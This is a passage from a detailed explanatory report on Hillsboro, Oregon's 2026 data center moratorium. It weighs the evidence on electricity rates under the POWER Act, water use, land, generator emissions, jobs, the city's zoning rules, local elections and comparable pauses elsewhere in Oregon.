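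Data centers' share of PGE's total demand is harder to find. Stanford's *& the West* reports that data centers use 11.4% of Oregon's electricity, but that figure includes Amazon's large campuses in eastern Oregon, which other utilities serve.

### Have they raised household bills?

Tualatin Riverkeepers argues that Hillsboro residents already pay for data centers' power. The group puts PGE's spending on transmission upgrades for data centers in Washington County at about $210 million, and links that spending to rate increases of more than 50% in five years.

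The transmission upgrades alone can't explain an increase that large. A typical household bill is now about $147 a month, so if it has risen 50%, the household pays about $590 a year more than before. The $210 million for the upgrades comes to about $218 for each of PGE's 963,000 customers, and a utility would normally recover that over decades. The group notes that substations and power plants cost extra, and those could explain more of the increase. But PGE also has to replace old equipment and meet the state's clean energy targets, and no public estimate separates those costs from the cost of serving data centers.

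Rates did rise faster for households than for big users. According to the supporters' flyer, household rates rose by 7.63 cents per kilowatt-hour between 2015 and 2024, while rates for large industrial customers, the class that then included data centers, rose by 2.08 cents. The gap is smaller in percentage terms because households started from a higher price. Before the POWER Act, data centers paid about 8 cents and households close to 20, according to Samayoa (2026), in *Portland General Electric’s data center customers to pay more for electricity*. Subtracting the increases from those prices to estimate the 2015 rates gives a rise of roughly 60% for households and 35% for large industrial customers.

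Large customers take power at high voltage and use it steadily, so each kilowatt-hour costs less to deliver, and their lower price does not prove a subsidy either. Whether they are subsidized depends on whether they pay for the plants and lines that PGE would not have built without them.

### How does the POWER Act work?

The POWER Act (House Bill 3546) requires investor-owned utilities to put data centers that can use 20 megawatts or more in their own rate class. The Oregon Public Utility Commission (PUC), which approves utilities' rates, first applied the law in May 2026. Oregon PUC's *Order No. 26-154* (2026) created a PGE rate class called Schedule 96. Schedule 96 covers landlords with data center tenants as well as companies that run their own servers. This matters in Hillsboro because most of its data centers are colocation facilities.

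The order protects other customers in several ways:

- **Minimum payments:** A data center must pay for at least 90% of the transmission and generation capacity in its contract. If it contracts for 100 megawatts and uses only 50, it pays as if it had used 90.
- **Local equipment:** It pays the full cost of expanding the local distribution system to serve it.
- **Long contracts:** State law requires contracts of at least ten years, and the order adds exit fees and penalties for using more power than agreed.
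- **Clean power:** PGE can't connect a new data center until it has enough emissions-free generation to stay on track for its climate targets.
- **Surcharge:** Sites with 100 megawatts or more of capacity pay an extra cent per kilowatt-hour, which funds energy efficiency, home repairs and similar help for households that struggle with their bills. A 100-megawatt site running at 80% of capacity would pay about $7 million a year.

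The minimum payments are meant to protect PGE's other customers if demand for computing is lower than expected. Without the payments, PGE could build a line for a data center that never filled up and then have to recover the cost from those customers.

The commission also adopted a "peak growth modifier", which divides the cost of new power plants and transmission according to which customers caused the growth in peak demand. As a simplified example with made-up numbers, suppose data centers accounted for one-fifth of PGE's peak demand but four-fifths of its recent growth. Under the modifier, data centers would pay about four-fifths of the cost of a new power plant, compared with about one-fifth if customers split the cost by total demand.

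PGE wanted to stop assigning an asset's costs this way after three years, a limit that would later rise to ten. The Oregon Citizens' Utility Board (CUB), a consumer group, objected that power plants last much longer. The commission agreed, so data centers will keep paying until someone shows that the asset no longer serves growth.

The new rates took effect on July 8, 2026. PGE had hoped to start on June 10, but commission staff asked for more time, and the resulting corrections slightly raised the rates for data centers, as OPB (2026) reported. Oregon PUC's *PUC approves PGE rate updates resulting in higher bills for data centers* gives the average changes:

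| Customers | Change in rates |
|---|---|
| Data centers | Up 29% |
| Households | Down 1.3% |
| Commercial | Down 2.1% |
| Other industrial | Down 1.4% |

A typical household saves $1.91 a month. The saving is small because the case only changed how customers split the bill, without reducing PGE's total revenue, and the extra money from a small number of data centers was spread over nearly a million other customers. Data centers now pay a little over 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, still about half the household price.

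### Does it stop data centers from shifting costs to households?

The law requires the commission to "mitigate the risk" of unwarranted cost shifting, which is weaker than the city's information page suggests when it says the law "ensures" big users pay for the demand they add. The order still leaves several ways for costs to reach households.

One of them concerns Hillsboro directly. A transmission project counts toward the growth modifier only if new or increasing demand triggered it, and PGE makes the first judgment. CUB complained that PGE treated the Hillsboro Reliability Project, a set of local grid upgrades, as a system-wide cost rather than a result of data center growth. If PGE treated similar projects the same way in future, households would keep paying a large part of their cost. The commission adopted PGE's definition with an addition from its own staff, and promised to keep evaluating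 the definition as new cases came up.

Timing is another problem. CUB told the commission that PGE often builds equipment two years before the data center it is meant for starts operating. Oregon law bars a utility from charging customers for property it isn't yet using to serve them. The commission was concerned that charging for equipment well in advance could break that rule, but left the question to a future rate case. The Alliance of Western Energy Consumers, which represents large industrial customers, said much of PGE's recent transmission work was for demand that hadn't arrived yet.

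The commission also acknowledged that very large customers compete for scarce clean energy and limited transmission capacity, which can raise prices across the region. No rate formula captures this effect well. The commission called it real but "difficult to isolate", and adopted the one-cent surcharge partly to offset it.

There is still no official estimate of what a Hillsboro household would pay if the data centers weren't there. Commission staff had proposed a study that might have helped produce one, by requiring PGE to compare its actual plans with what it would build if it had no large new customers. The commission declined, partly because the planning process was already very complicated and partly because it thought the growth modifier used more detailed information.

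The Data Center Coalition, a trade group for data center companies, opposed the order's growth modifier and warned that regulators could manipulate it to keep lowering household rates. PGE welcomed the order's "new tools" for making data centers pay for growth, according to OPB's *Portland General Electric to increase data center rates by 29%* (2026).

The new rates should greatly reduce the direct costs that data centers pass on to households, but the regional effects will be harder to stop. The new rate class excludes data centers below 20 megawatts. The law also expires in 2035, according to a presentation by commission staff members Moser and Stevens (2026), while some of the power lines that PGE builds for data centers will last decades longer.

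### Do data centers use a lot of Hillsboro's water?

Data centers use little of Hillsboro's water directly. The city estimates that they used about 111 million gallons in 2025, or 1.76% of the 6.3 billion gallons it supplied. That is about as much as 1,500 typical single-family homes use. City officials Iverson and Dias (2026) gave a state committee nearly the same figure, 112 million gallons, compared with 3.1 billion for other industrial customers and 1.6 billion for single-family homes.

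The main reason is the cooling equipment. Most of the city's data centers use closed-loop systems, which recirculate the same water, like a car radiator, according to the City of Hillsboro's *Data Center Water Use in Hillsboro* (2026). Some large data centers elsewhere use evaporative cooling, which needs a constant supply of new water.

The city estimates that 14 data center sites in Hillsboro together used about 304,000 gallons of water a day, or roughly 22,000 each. Tualatin Riverkeepers warns that even smaller data centers can use 300,000 to 500,000 gallons a day, which may be right for some data centers but is far above the average for these 14.

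The city's estimate has gaps, however. The water department doesn't track data centers as a separate customer type, so it matched its records to a list of addresses from economic development staff. The city acknowledges in a fact sheet that the department also has no figures for the part of Hillsboro served by the Tualatin Valley Water District. A single evaporatively cooled campus there could raise the total considerably.

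Data centers may also use more water on summer days than their annual average, but the city does not publish their peak use. The city can treat 41.7 million gallons a day and needs about 30 million on its busiest day. If data centers used five times their average on that day, they would need about 1.5 million gallons, a small part of the available capacity.

Two other claims about water need more evidence:

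- **Rates:** The city states that more data centers would not raise household water rates, because it sets each customer class's rates to cover the cost of serving it. But its Utilities Commission has asked for a review of whether data centers are in the right class. Residents will help pay for a new $1.6 billion regional pipeline, although planning for it began 30 years ago and it won't reach the north industrial area until at least the mid-2030s.
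- **Warm wastewater:** Tualatin Riverkeepers warns that cooling water can warm wastewater by 5 to 15 degrees Fahrenheit, which could harm salmon in the Tualatin River. At the city's estimated volumes, this looks unlikely for the sewer system as a whole. If data centers returned all their water 15 degrees warmer, it would warm the city's combined wastewater by only about a quarter of a degree. The effect could be larger in an individual sewer, and the group's concern about chemicals in cooling water is a separate question that temperature figures can't answer.

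None of this includes the water used to generate data centers' electricity. Some power plants evaporate water for cooling, and water also evaporates from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. This could easily exceed the 111 million gallons, but most of it would come from rivers and reservoirs outside Hillsboro. Oregon has no combined total even for the water data centers use directly, according to Water Policy Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026), a discussion draft for state policymakers. The draft also warns that the industry's standard measure, liters of water per kilowatt-hour of computing, leaves out water used off-site. A data center can therefore score well with a cooling system that uses less water but more electricity.

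### What else could the land have held?

The city usually says that data centers occupy about 8% of the North Hillsboro Industrial Area. But Mike Rogoway of The Oregonian said on KLCC that they had taken up a great deal of the city's remaining industrial land and that Hillsboro was almost out of it.

Both claims can be right, because the 8% is a share of the whole industrial area, which works out to more than 5,000 acres, and other businesses had already built on much of that. A company looking for a site today would care more about how much of the vacant land data centers have taken, but the city doesn't appear to have published that figure.

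The loss of farmland is easier to see, but it is hard to tell how much of it data centers caused. The Shute-Meierjurgen farm once overlooked 600 acres of pasture and orchard, and fewer than four acres remain, according to Courthouse News. Both warehouses and data centers now surround it. Aaron Nichols, who has also farmed in upstate New York, estimates that the land around Hillsboro is about two and a half times as productive as land there.

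But much of this land was already inside the urban growth boundary and set aside for industry. Without data centers, most of it would probably have gone to factories or warehouses, which would also have destroyed the soil. The loss of farmland is a stronger argument against data centers where demand for them creates pressure to expand the boundary, as the failed state bill last winter would have done.

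Tualatin Riverkeepers says that builders often fill wetlands and cover ground that used to absorb rain, which can increase flooding and erosion. Agencies review these effects for each project, but the group says no state or federal agency is responsible for adding them up across Hillsboro.

The strongest argument about land is that a factory would have employed more people on it. Oregon Business reported that the Reser's Fine Foods plant in Hillsboro employed 400 people in 2016 and the Infomart data center employed seven, although their tax breaks were similar in size. But a factory can also use more water. One solar panel plant, now closed, used about 150 million gallons a year, more than all the data centers in the city's estimate combined.

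Newer data centers may use land more efficiently. The city's economic development director, Dias, listed multistory buildings and the reuse of existing buildings among recent trends in Hillsboro.

### How much do the backup generators pollute?

Data centers keep diesel generators in case the grid fails. Hillsboro has 16 of the 39 data center campuses with state air permits, according to a July presentation by Loyd (2026) of the Oregon Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ). The 39 campuses have 2,482 large generators with a total capacity of 6,328 megawatts. In 2012, the permitted capacity statewide was 135 megawatts.

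The presentation doesn't include the number of generators in Hillsboro. Dividing the total by the number of campuses would give a misleading estimate, because some of Amazon's sites in eastern Oregon are far larger than any data center campus in the city.

The generators are off most of the time. Operators run them briefly for tests and maintenance, and longer during outages. Diesel exhaust contains fine particles, which can damage the heart and lungs, and nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

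Oregon DEQ offers a faster permit to data centers that install modern pollution controls on their backup generators, including particle filters and a system that breaks down nitrogen oxides. To qualify, the whole site must emit no more than 50 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour during testing and maintenance. An operator can meet that limit by testing a few generators at a time, but during a power outage it needs to run all of them at once.

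A long regional outage is therefore the most worrying case. A 2021 ice storm cut power to more than 300,000 Oregonians in the Willamette Valley, some for days, according to OPB (2026). If that happened again, many of Hillsboro's generators could run at once, close to homes and schools. Older generators without modern controls would do the most harm.

Companies' filings with the state consist mainly of calculations. QTS's application for its Hillsboro campus, which the consultancy ERM (2019) prepared, uses the number of generators and the expected emissions of each to estimate total nitrogen oxide emissions. For Aligned's campus in Washington County, Trinity Consultants' *Modeling Protocol and Risk Assessment Work Plan* describes how the company would model long-term health risks, including at places where children spend time. Models like these are a normal way to decide on a permit before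 construction, but they can't show what people nearby are breathing. Neither the city nor DEQ appears to have published air measurements from Hillsboro's data center district.

Governor Tina Kotek has also put companies' new plans on hold by pausing certain air and water permits for data centers until July 2027, according to OPB's *Oregon counties, cities say data center moratorium could cost them millions* (2026).

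There is even less information on noise. Courthouse News mentions a server farm humming across the street from the Shute-Meierjurgen farm, but no sound measurements for Hillsboro seem to be public. Cooling fans can run day and night, and generators are louder but run much less often. Measurements would need to cover both, preferably at the nearest homes and at night.

### How many people work there?

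The best local figure comes from Tualatin Riverkeepers, which counts 284 jobs in the 2025–26 tax year at 11 major data center operators in Washington County that received tax breaks, but it fits the figures in the lawsuit. That is about 26 jobs per operator, and Courthouse News likewise reports that a data center usually employs a couple of dozen people. Rogoway gave a lower number on KLCC, "just a few dozen in Hillsboro", but may have been loosely describing a single site.

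The figure of 284 probably doesn't include everyone who works at the data centers. It leaves out employees of operators without tax breaks and may leave out security guards, cleaners and technicians who work for contractors. Even triple that number would be small for an industry that occupies more than 400 acres.

On jobs, the City of Hillsboro cites a 2025 study by the accounting firm PwC, which found that data centers in Oregon created 9,310 direct jobs in 2023. PwC also counted 38,380 jobs at suppliers ("indirect" jobs) and at the shops and other businesses where all these workers spend their money ("induced" jobs).

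The PwC figure is of little use for estimating data center jobs in Hillsboro, because it covers the whole state and the city gives no local breakdown. It also seems to count much more than data center staff. Hillsboro has about 40% of Oregon's permitted data center campuses, but the local count of 284 is only 3% of PwC's 9,310. Larger campuses in eastern Oregon and gaps in the local count could explain part of that difference, but probably not all of it. Such estimates also don't subtract the jobs another business might have created on the same land.

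The study suggests that the jobs it counts pay reasonably well. It puts total labor income at more than $4.1 billion, or about $86,000 per job if that covers all three categories. That average is far above the minimum wages Hillsboro requires in return for tax breaks, but it doesn't show what a technician in Hillsboro earns, because most of the jobs are outside data centers.

### What is the economic case for data centers?

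The chamber of commerce and the unions that opposed the moratorium have a better case than one would expect from the staffing figures, because much of the benefit of data centers is not counted in their own payrolls.

Building a data center takes skilled workers to install a great deal of electrical and cooling equipment. Critics leave these jobs out because each project ends. But electricians normally move from project to project, and with seven sites under construction or seeking permits in July, a worker in Hillsboro could finish one data center and start on another. Companies also refit their buildings as equipment ages. The unions therefore had good reason to worry that a pause, even one that let existing projects continue, might leave their members without the next job.

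There are no public figures for how many people build data centers in Hillsboro, how long they work there or how many of them live nearby. Bartholomew reported that Tino, the carpenter who spoke at the June 2 meeting, thought the boost to local construction was limited. The city could settle part of this argument by asking contractors for their payroll records.

The chamber mainly argued that data centers are critical infrastructure. Manufacturers, hospitals and banks all depend on computing, and the city believes that being close to a data center can be very important to some of them. If so, data centers may help Hillsboro keep employers that create many more jobs than the data centers do. The finding that 80% of the city's data centers support technology industries is consistent with this, but it does not show how many of those technology customers are in Hillsboro, or how many would leave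 if the next data center were built elsewhere.

Data centers also pay tens of millions of dollars a year in property tax, even after their exemptions, and they need few public services because so few people work in them. Fees from companies with exemptions, including some that are not data centers, have helped support about 4,648 first-generation and low-income college students.

This case is strongest when the site would otherwise sit empty, and weaker when a manufacturer would have taken it, paid similar taxes and hired hundreds of people. The difference matters more in Hillsboro than in most cities because so little industrial land is left, but nobody has published an estimate of how many manufacturers have looked for land there and failed to find it.

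### What will the city's own studies cover?

On June 9, the council requested environmental and economic studies, which were due to begin in the summer or fall. The city promised research on its "unique conditions".

The Portland Focal reported that the studies were under way by mid-November. The city planned to share the results with residents and take comments before finishing its 2027 design and environmental rules. As of early December, it does not appear to have published any results, a detailed scope, a budget or the name of a contractor.

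An economic study that counts only jobs and spending will make data centers look good, since almost any large investment creates some of both. A more useful study would compare them with other industries that could use the same land. The biggest gaps in the environmental evidence are generator emissions during a long outage, noise, and water use in the Tualatin Valley Water District's part of the city.

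Council member Kipperlyn Sinclair and other critics also want a public dashboard showing each data center's water use, energy use and number of jobs. Much of this information exists, because utilities already meter water and energy, and companies with tax breaks already report jobs. Companies might object that figures for a single site would reveal too much about their business.

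## What did the city do with the 120 days, and was the pause extended?

The city used the first 120 days to decide where data centers and batteries could go, and left most rules on how to build them for 2027. The council adopted the first set of rules in October. It was due to vote on November 17 on extending the moratorium, but as of early December neither the city nor the press appears to have reported the result.

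### Why did the city split the work in two?

The City of Hillsboro published this plan after the July vote:

| | Phase I: summer and fall 2026 | Phase II: winter and spring 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Land use | Define the uses and decide which zones allow, limit or prohibit them | Set development and design standards |
| Utilities | Make data center developers confirm that utility service is available before they apply | Explore a utility affordability program |
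| Taxes and fees | No changes planned | Revise the community service fee and the enterprise zone policy |
| Research and state policy | Begin the environmental and economic studies | Carry out state recommendations and changes |

The Phase II standards could cover building height, buffers and green building requirements. The city put them off to gather local evidence, so that the standards "can withstand legal challenges".

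This makes sense for something like a buffer. If the city required 500 feet between a data center and a school, a developer could ask why 200 feet wasn't enough, and the city has no published noise or air measurements to answer with. The city needs less technical evidence to decide that a data center doesn't belong in a shopping district.

The drawback is that anyone who applied between the two phases could avoid the Phase II standards, because the rules in force on the filing date would apply. Extending the moratorium would prevent this, and the city raised that possibility from the start.

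The tax and fee changes don't depend on the moratorium, which covers only land use. They probably won't affect the 17 tax breaks from the spring. They matter more for the future of the enterprise zone, because the council will be revising the zone's policy about a year before it has to decide whether to renew the zone.

Under the utility requirement, a developer is supposed to check for a possible shortage of power or water before applying. Previously, staff looked at a project's infrastructure needs during land use review, according to Dias. Checking earlier could help developers avoid what happened to Aligned, which finished a data center in Hillsboro before PGE could promise it full power. It's unclear what proof the city will accept, or whether a utility's confirmation would reserve any capacity for the project.

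### How did the new rules get through?

The city planned to release its draft 24 hours before the Planning Commission discussed it on August 12. The commission took no public comment at that session, but residents could answer an online survey from August 12 to September 6 and testify at a hearing on August 26.

Staff had only about two weeks after the moratorium vote to prepare and release the draft, but the formal process that followed was not unusually fast. The schedule for the data center rules allowed 41 days from the Planning Commission's hearing on August 26 to the council's second reading on October 6. City of Hillsboro's *Code Amendments* shows that a set of transportation rules took the same time in 2025.

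At the August 26 hearing, residents raised concerns about environmental effects, loopholes and weak protections, according to Govly's automated summary, *Hillsboro Planning Commission Meeting August 26, 2026* (2026). Commissioners discussed adding buffers around schools and requiring public hearings for new projects. They also disagreed about the pace of the work and whether the proposed limits went far enough.

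The commission put off its decision until September 9, a date that was not in the city's published schedule, to give staff time to provide more information and possible revisions. The delay also gave more residents time to answer the survey before a decision, because the original hearing date fell 11 days before the survey closed.

The council was due to hold its first reading on September 15 and its second on October 6, with public comment at both. The Portland Focal reported that the council approved the rules unanimously in October. The article mistakenly says the moratorium followed that vote, when it came more than two months earlier, but the October date matches the city's schedule.

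### Where can a data center go now?

The Portland Focal reported that the October rules cover where data centers and energy storage facilities can operate and how they must seek approval, but it did not give details. The best available guide to those details is the draft the City of Hillsboro described in its August survey, though the final ordinance may differ, especially since the Planning Commission had asked for possible revisions.

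Hillsboro's code gives each use one of four labels in each zone: permitted, permitted with limitations, conditional or prohibited. Data centers used to fall under "Industrial Services", and giving them a separate category lets the city restrict them without also restricting its other uses, such as machine shops. The council had already tightened the rules for Industrial Services in September 2025, when it clarified that the Urban Center-Mixed Use zone prohibits them.

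The draft would prohibit standalone data centers everywhere except in the Industrial Park and Industrial Sanctuary zones. In those two zones, it would cap the total land they could occupy:

| Zone | Already built or approved | Proposed limit | Room for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Park | About 203 acres | 215 acres | 12 acres |
| Industrial Sanctuary | About 293 acres | 310 acres | 17 acres |
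| Both | About 496 acres | 525 acres | 29 acres |

The limits are close to a freeze, as each is only about 6% above the existing acreage. This suggests that the city started from the existing total and added a small allowance. Neither zone would have room for another data center site of average size (about 25 acres), though a few small ones could still fit.

Developers had planned much more than this. The five potential sites the city knew of in June covered about 177 acres. By July, the city's count of built and pending sites had grown by two, adding 100 acres. If both were among those five, about 77 acres of potential sites remained, more than twice what the draft would allow. However, some of that land could be in Jackson East, which these figures leave out because it already had its own acreage limits.

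The draft could also create a problem for companies with new tax breaks. The spring applications included four vacant sites, and a company whose site still lacked land use approval might have to compete for the remaining acreage.

For a developer, the draft would change the rules roughly as follows:

| Project | Before the moratorium | Under the August draft |
|---|---|---|
| 25-acre data center in Industrial Sanctuary | Generally allowed, with no public hearing | Not allowed, because only 17 acres remain |
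| 10-acre data center in Industrial Park | Generally allowed, with no public hearing | Possible, if nobody else has used the remaining 12 acres |
| Standalone data center in the Commercial-General zone | Allowed | Prohibited |
| Server hall for a factory's own use | No separate data center category | Allowed as an accessory use, with limits |
| Grid battery | No specific rules, so staff had to fit it into an existing category | A separate use with its own limits |

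### What do the limits leave open?

Acreage limits don't control how much electricity or water data centers use. A company could build taller or install more powerful equipment without using another acre. Height limits in Phase II could restrict taller buildings, but they wouldn't stop a company from fitting more computing power on each floor.

The limits would do more to protect land for factories. In April, Dias listed rising land prices as a trend, and a developer that can't build a data center on a site has little reason to outbid a manufacturer for it. But land already approved for a data center could become more valuable, because competitors would struggle to get new sites approved.

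The exception for accessory data centers should let a chip maker run its own servers, but it needs careful wording because a developer might try to use it to attach a commercial data center to a small factory. The city said the limits could cover the size and type of data center. A rule that the servers must support the main business would stop a company from renting out its server hall, which a size limit alone would not do.

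The draft defines battery storage broadly, as one or more devices, assembled together, that store electricity mainly to supply a building or the grid. That clearly includes PGE's Constable battery and the battery at Aligned's data center. Read literally, it could also include a battery in someone's garage, so the rules would need a minimum size or an exemption for home systems. The survey didn't mention either, and didn't say which zones would allow large batteries.

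### Does a new data center need a public hearing?

The October rules may have changed the review procedure, but it isn't clear whether they require a hearing. The Portland Focal says they cover how projects "must seek approval", which could refer to public hearings, the new utility check or both.

At its August 26 meeting, the Planning Commission also considered an Islamic center's proposal to add a 10,000-square-foot recreation building. Commissioners questioned the project's traffic safety, water supply and public access, then continued the hearing to September 23 so that the plans could be refined. Under the old rules, staff could approve a data center many times larger without a hearing at which commissioners could raise such questions.

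Few standalone projects could apply under tight acreage limits, so a hearing would matter more for batteries and expansions of existing data centers, if the final rules allow them.

### Did the council extend the moratorium?

The original moratorium was due to end on November 24. The day before the council was due to vote on an extension at its November 17 meeting, the Portland Focal reported that the extension would keep the moratorium in place until late May 2027. There seems to be no public report of the vote count, the council's findings or a new end date.

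In early December, the City of Hillsboro still said on its project page that the council "could extend" the moratorium. This is weak evidence that the council voted against extending it, because the city also hadn't updated the page to say the moratorium had ended.

An extension seems likely. The council had adopted the moratorium unanimously, its Phase II work was unfinished, and an extension had been part of the plan since the summer. In late October, OPB reported that Hillsboro officials had embraced the push to slow and regulate data centers. Any extension probably kept the same terms, since changing them would have meant repeating the full adoption process.

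The strongest argument against an extension was that the council's new zoning rules from October may have solved much of the original problem. State law requires the city to find that the problem still exists before extending the moratorium. If only 29 acres remained open to standalone data centers, the city would have to explain why it still needed to stop every application. It could answer that even a small project should meet the Phase II standards, and that existing data centers might expand.

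The practical difference also depends on the final zoning rules. If they resemble the draft, a developer with a large new site would gain little from the end of the moratorium. Battery developers and companies expanding existing data centers could gain much more, because they might be able to file before the city finishes its design standards. New data centers would still face the governor's pause on certain environmental permits, which lasts until July 2027.

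### What did the work cost the city?

The city acknowledged that it had reassigned staff to meet the schedule and that housing and other code projects "may move more slowly" as a result. It did not say how many people it reassigned, which housing projects might be delayed or for how long.

Housing construction could continue during the moratorium because developers could still apply under the existing housing rules. The delay affected only planned changes to those rules. An extension could prolong that delay, because Phase II covers design, taxes and fees and is at least as complicated as Phase I.

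### Who won in November?

Voters gave three of the council's seven seats to Diana Jackson, Karim Delgado and Dorian Russell, critics of the city's data center policy who ran together as the "Seeds of Change" slate. According to The Portland Focal's *Progressive Slate Wins All Three Hillsboro City Council Races* (2026), they campaigned against large tax breaks and uncontrolled data center growth, and promised to prioritize affordability and housing. The housing promise could conflict with their data center goals, at least for a while, if planners must keep putting off housing work to write data center rules.

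The Portland Focal describes the three seats as open, which normally means no incumbent was running. But Courthouse News had earlier described the races as challenges to incumbents. The incumbents may have dropped out, or one of the reports may be wrong.

Mayor Beach Pace was not on the ballot. Pace won a four-year term in 2024 with 72% of the vote and took office in January 2025, according to the City of Hillsboro's *Beach Pace Will Be Hillsboro’s 51st Mayor, 3 New Councilors Elected* (2024).

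Council member Kipperlyn Sinclair, who is suing the city and county over the tax breaks, won the District 4 seat on the Washington County commission. Sinclair led former Hillsboro mayor Steve Callaway by 50.7% to 48.5% when Callaway conceded, according to The Portland Focal's *Kipperlyn Sinclair Wins Washington County District 4 Commissioner Race* (2026). In early results from the May primary, Callaway had 35.8% and Sinclair was third with 18.0%, according to criticalreport's *City Councilmember Vanessa Nordyke Unseats Julie Hoy as Mayor of Salem, Oregon*. Only the top two advanced, so Sinclair must have moved into second as counting continued.

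Sinclair's win means the new commissioner will help govern a county that Sinclair is suing. Sinclair may have to stay out of the county's decisions about the case.

Elsewhere in the county:

- **Commission chair:** Commissioners Pam Treece and Nafisa Fai advanced from the May primary to a November runoff. On November 13, OPB's *Progressives dominate in Washington County elections* (2026) reported that a candidate backed by the county's Democratic Party was leading the race for the county's top job, but votes were still being counted.
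- **Commission District 2:** Felicita Monteblanco, a planning commissioner, won outright in May with about 52% of the vote.
- **State Senate:** Myrna Muñoz, a Hillsboro Democrat, won a seat. Muñoz told Brannan that the county had "been sold out to these corporations" and hoped the winners would make it friendlier to working families.

OPB also reported that 15 of the 17 candidates backed by the county's Democrats had won. OPB's *Data centers, ICE and the DSA* (2026) described local races in which data centers, immigration enforcement and the role of the Democratic Socialists of America were all deciding issues.

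Brannan interviewed five of the winners, all skeptical of data centers. Each planned to rein in the industry and make the county more affordable, goals they saw as connected. Their main aim at the state level is a three-year moratorium on new data centers.

### What can the new council change?

The winners take office in early January 2027, so only the outgoing council voted on November 17. The new members will be in office for most of Phase II, including the design standards and the tax policy.

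The slate is one vote short of a majority on the seven-member council, and Sinclair's departure makes the count harder to predict. If Sinclair held one of the three seats on the November ballot, critics of the tax breaks gained only two seats. If Sinclair's term runs past January, the council will have a fourth seat to fill, and whoever fills it could decide close votes.

The new members may have more influence over the tax breaks than over the moratorium, because the old council had already supported the moratorium unanimously. The council could raise the fees companies pay, add conditions for future applicants or let the enterprise zone expire in 2028, but it can't simply vote to cancel the exemptions staff approved in the spring.

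## How does Hillsboro's pause compare with other action in Oregon?

Oregon governments restricted data centers in several ways in 2026, each blocking a different step of a project. Hillsboro's moratorium blocks land use applications, an early step, in a city where companies were eager to build. Most of the other cities and counties that acted had no data center applications to stop.

| Government | Action in 2026 | What it stops | Projects waiting |
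|---|---|---|---|
| Hood River | Moratorium on April 27, renewed in November | Accepting, processing and approving applications | None in April |
| Hillsboro | 120-day moratorium on July 27 | New land use applications, including for batteries | Up to seven sites, which could continue |
| Woodburn | 120-day moratorium on September 14 | Accepting, reviewing and approving permits and proposals | None |
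| Washington County | Resolution acknowledging public concern | Nothing | None |
| Beaverton | Resolution supporting a ban | Nothing | Not reported |
| State of Oregon | Governor's directive on October 9 | Air and water pollution permits | At least one, in Boardman |

### Was Hillsboro first in the state?

Hood River, a small city in the Columbia River Gorge, approved a data center moratorium three months before Hillsboro did, although Bartholomew reported in July that Hillsboro was the first Oregon city to enact one. Hood River's council voted unanimously on April 27 for a moratorium lasting until December 31, according to Columbia Gorge News. Walker and Zeigenfuss later wrote in the same newspaper that the vote took place on April 13, but that was when the council asked staff to draft the resolution.

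Hood River's moratorium had little to stop, since nobody had applied to build a data center there. Gorge Radio's *HR Council Moves Toward Moratorium On Data Center Development* reported that the standard site is about 40 acres and that the city had no suitable parcel of that size. Councilor Anna Cavaleri voted to have staff draft the resolution but called it "a solution looking for a problem". Councilor Doug Stepina, who proposed the pause, argued that a shortage of land "doesn't mean there's no land". Hillsboro's data center sites start at 3.5 acres, which supports Stepina's argument. The council renewed the pause in November, and Walker's *Data center pause renewed by Hood River City Council* described it as largely symbolic.

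Hood River's resolution also probably did not meet the state's moratorium law. The law requires 45 days' notice to the state, so for an April 27 hearing, staff would have had to write by March 13, a month before the council discussed the idea. The resolution ran for 248 days, about twice the 120 days the law initially allows for a moratorium like Hillsboro's. Nobody had much reason to challenge it because there were no applicants.

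Hood River was the first to adopt a moratorium, and Hillsboro appears to have been the first city to adopt one that developers would notice. Some Oregon cities had already banned data centers in their codes, according to Bartholomew's article. Those bans are stronger than a moratorium because they have no end date.

### What did other cities and counties do?

Woodburn, a city between Portland and Salem, used the same 120-day period as Hillsboro. Its pause appears broader as written. According to the City of Woodburn's *Woodburn Declares A 120-Day Data Center Moratorium* (2026), it stops the city from reviewing and approving projects as well as from accepting new ones. It would have stalled any pending projects, but there were none. The California company Verrus had looked at Woodburn but had no near-term plans to build there, according to OPB's *Woodburn council passes moratorium on new data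 centers* (2026).

Woodburn's main concern was water. City Manager Scott Derickson told OPB that a single project could need more than the city can provide. Hillsboro has much less reason to worry about water, since data centers used less than 2% of what it supplied in 2025. Even so, the length of Woodburn's pause (120 days, with a possible six-month extension) matches the "compelling need" ground, which Hillsboro appears to have used, rather than the ground for shortages.

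Reports disagree about whether Salem had passed a moratorium. Some OPB articles list it among the cities that had, but OPB (2026) reported on August 11 that the city council had voted to begin adopting one. Daily Tidings also described Salem as having started the process. Because of the 45-day notice, at least six weeks must pass between deciding to hold a hearing and adopting a moratorium. In mid-September, Salem was still preparing for the first of three town halls on data centers, so it had probably started the process that summer but not yet adopted a moratorium.

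Clackamas County, south of Portland, considered a moratorium in August even though officials knew of only one data center there and had received no applications. Bartholomew (2026), in *Clackamas County to consider data center moratorium*, reported that Commissioner Diana Helm wanted a pause until state lawmakers could act, a month after saying that the county "can and should" have data centers. Commissioner Paul Savas wanted rules in place before an application arrived, which is sensible because no developer has yet gained the right to build under the old rules.

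Washington County, which includes Hillsboro, declined to adopt a formal moratorium. Its commissioners instead agreed to draft a resolution acknowledging residents' concerns and called the result "a de facto moratorium". This label is misleading because, as Daily Tidings reported, the county would still have to approve any data center application that met its criteria. If staff refused to process one, the state's land use board could treat the refusal as a moratorium, as it did in Stayton.

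Doing nothing carried little risk for the county because only eight parcels under its control met the zoning criteria for data centers, and all eight were already developed. The county's decision doesn't affect land inside Hillsboro. Two other cities in the county, Beaverton and Tigard, also did not adopt a moratorium. Beaverton passed a resolution in favor of a ban, while Tigard told its staff to stop working on the issue. A large data center was unlikely in either city.

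### What did the governor pause?

Governor Tina Kotek at first left the matter to local governments. In August, her office announced her support for local moratoriums and acknowledged that the state lacked authority to impose one statewide. On September 8, Kotek told state agencies to stop work through July 1, 2027, on unapproved requests to lease, buy or cross state property for data centers. This had little immediate effect. Kotek's office said no agency was considering such a project, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026), a reprint of an Oregon Capital Chronicle story.

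The next step went much further because it also affected private land. In a letter dated October 9, Kotek directed the Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) to pause pollution permits for new and expanding data centers until July. The directive covers three kinds of permit, as OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026) explains:

- **Air permits**, which large data centers need mainly for their diesel backup generators.
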